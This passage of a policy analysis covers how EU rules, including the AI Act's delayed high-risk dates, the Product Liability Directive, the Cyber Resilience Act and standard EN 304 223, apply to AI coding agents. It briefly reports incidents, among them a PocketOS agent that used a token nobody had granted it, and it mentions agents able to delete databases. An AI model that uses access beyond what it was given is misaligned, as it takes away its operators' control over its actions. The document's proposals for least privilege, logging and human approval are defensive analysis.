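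The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety laws. Coding agents are not on the high-risk list, so Article 15 would have done little about most of the incidents involving them, regardless of when it took effect.

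The revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that people use online, so it covers some services that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to show that a defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect.

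The directive protects private individuals. If the flaw in the accounting program destroyed a family's household records, the family could claim for the loss under the directive, but a shop that lost its business accounts could not. A court can presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule. A manufacturer that failed to meet its duties under the Cyber Resilience Act might therefore face a claim as well as a fine.

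### From the 2023 guidelines to EN 304 223

Other European rules come closer to addressing the problem of a coding agent with too much access, but they are voluntary. They began with *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA published with partners from many other countries in November 2023. Despite the title, the guidelines cover deployment, operation and maintenance as well as design and development. CISA had therefore endorsed this broader approach eight months before NIST's profile left out operation.

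The British government developed the guidelines into a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code has 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, the end of a system's life. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification later that year and then into a full European standard, EN 304 223. The standard distinguishes the developers of an AI system from its operators and gives duties to both. A firm that runs a coding agent on its own computers is an operator, so it has duties under the standard even if it isn't an AI company.

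Several of its provisions would apply to such a firm:

- **Permissions.** An AI system should have only the access to other systems that its function requires, and someone should assess the risks of that access.
- **Monitoring.** Operators should log what the system does and look for unexpected behaviour.
- **Updates.** Developers should test a major update as if it were a new model, and help operators to prepare for changes.
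- **End of life.** When an organization retires a system, it should securely delete the data and configuration details. It would be sensible to cancel the system's tokens at the same time, and to check that they no longer work, as Cline failed to do.

The provision on permissions is the most useful of these. Cline's maintainers, had they followed it, would have asked why an agent that sorts bug reports needed to run commands. The provision applies less well to PocketOS, because the agent used a token that nobody had given it. An auditor who looked only at the permissions PocketOS had granted might have approved the set-up, so the standard also needs a rule on where people store keys.

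Following EN 304 223 does not by itself prove compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act has its own standards, and companies that follow those listed in the EU's Official Journal are legally presumed to comply.

### Cost, vagueness and small producers

Security duties cost small producers more in proportion to their income. To illustrate with invented figures, if testing, paperwork and five years of support cost €20,000 a year, they would take 0.5 percent of the revenue of a company with €4 million in sales, but a third of the income of a developer who earns €60,000 from a single program. Some such developers may stop selling in the EU or give their software away, which would leave customers with fewer products covered by the full rules.

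The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage matters only to companies with a turnover above €600 million, so the Spanish company faces the same €15 million ceiling as one a hundred times its size. But authorities have to take a company's size into account and keep fines proportionate. The Act also spares micro and small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, which helps companies that have no staff working on Sundays. These provisions do not reduce the cost of the work itself. But if manufacturers do not pay for repairs, the cost of break-ins falls on their customers, and careful companies have to compete with rivals that save money by leaving flaws unfixed.

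The Act's vague wording makes the cost harder to plan for. Its first requirement is an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", and engineers could reasonably disagree about what that means for an AI assistant. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's analysis, reports that a year of preparing companies for the Act had revealed uncertainties about software, open source, remote processing and older products. The Commission's guidance addresses these with 67 practical examples, but it is not binding.

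Standards should help, but they are arriving late. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first standard to 18 November 2026, less than 13 months before most of the duties begin. This standard sets out general principles for products from design to decommissioning, and more than 30 others are in preparation. A small company that waits for the standard closest to its product may have little time to act on it.

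The Act's broad wording also helps it apply to newer AI tools. Lawmakers finished it in October 2024, before coding agents were widespread. Detailed rules for the AI tools of that time would already be out of date, but a duty to limit the damage from an incident also covers an agent that can delete a database. The details can go into standards, which are easier to revise than a law. Standards for coding agents should be specific enough to test. For example, they could require that an agent cannot publish a release or erase a backup without a person's approval.
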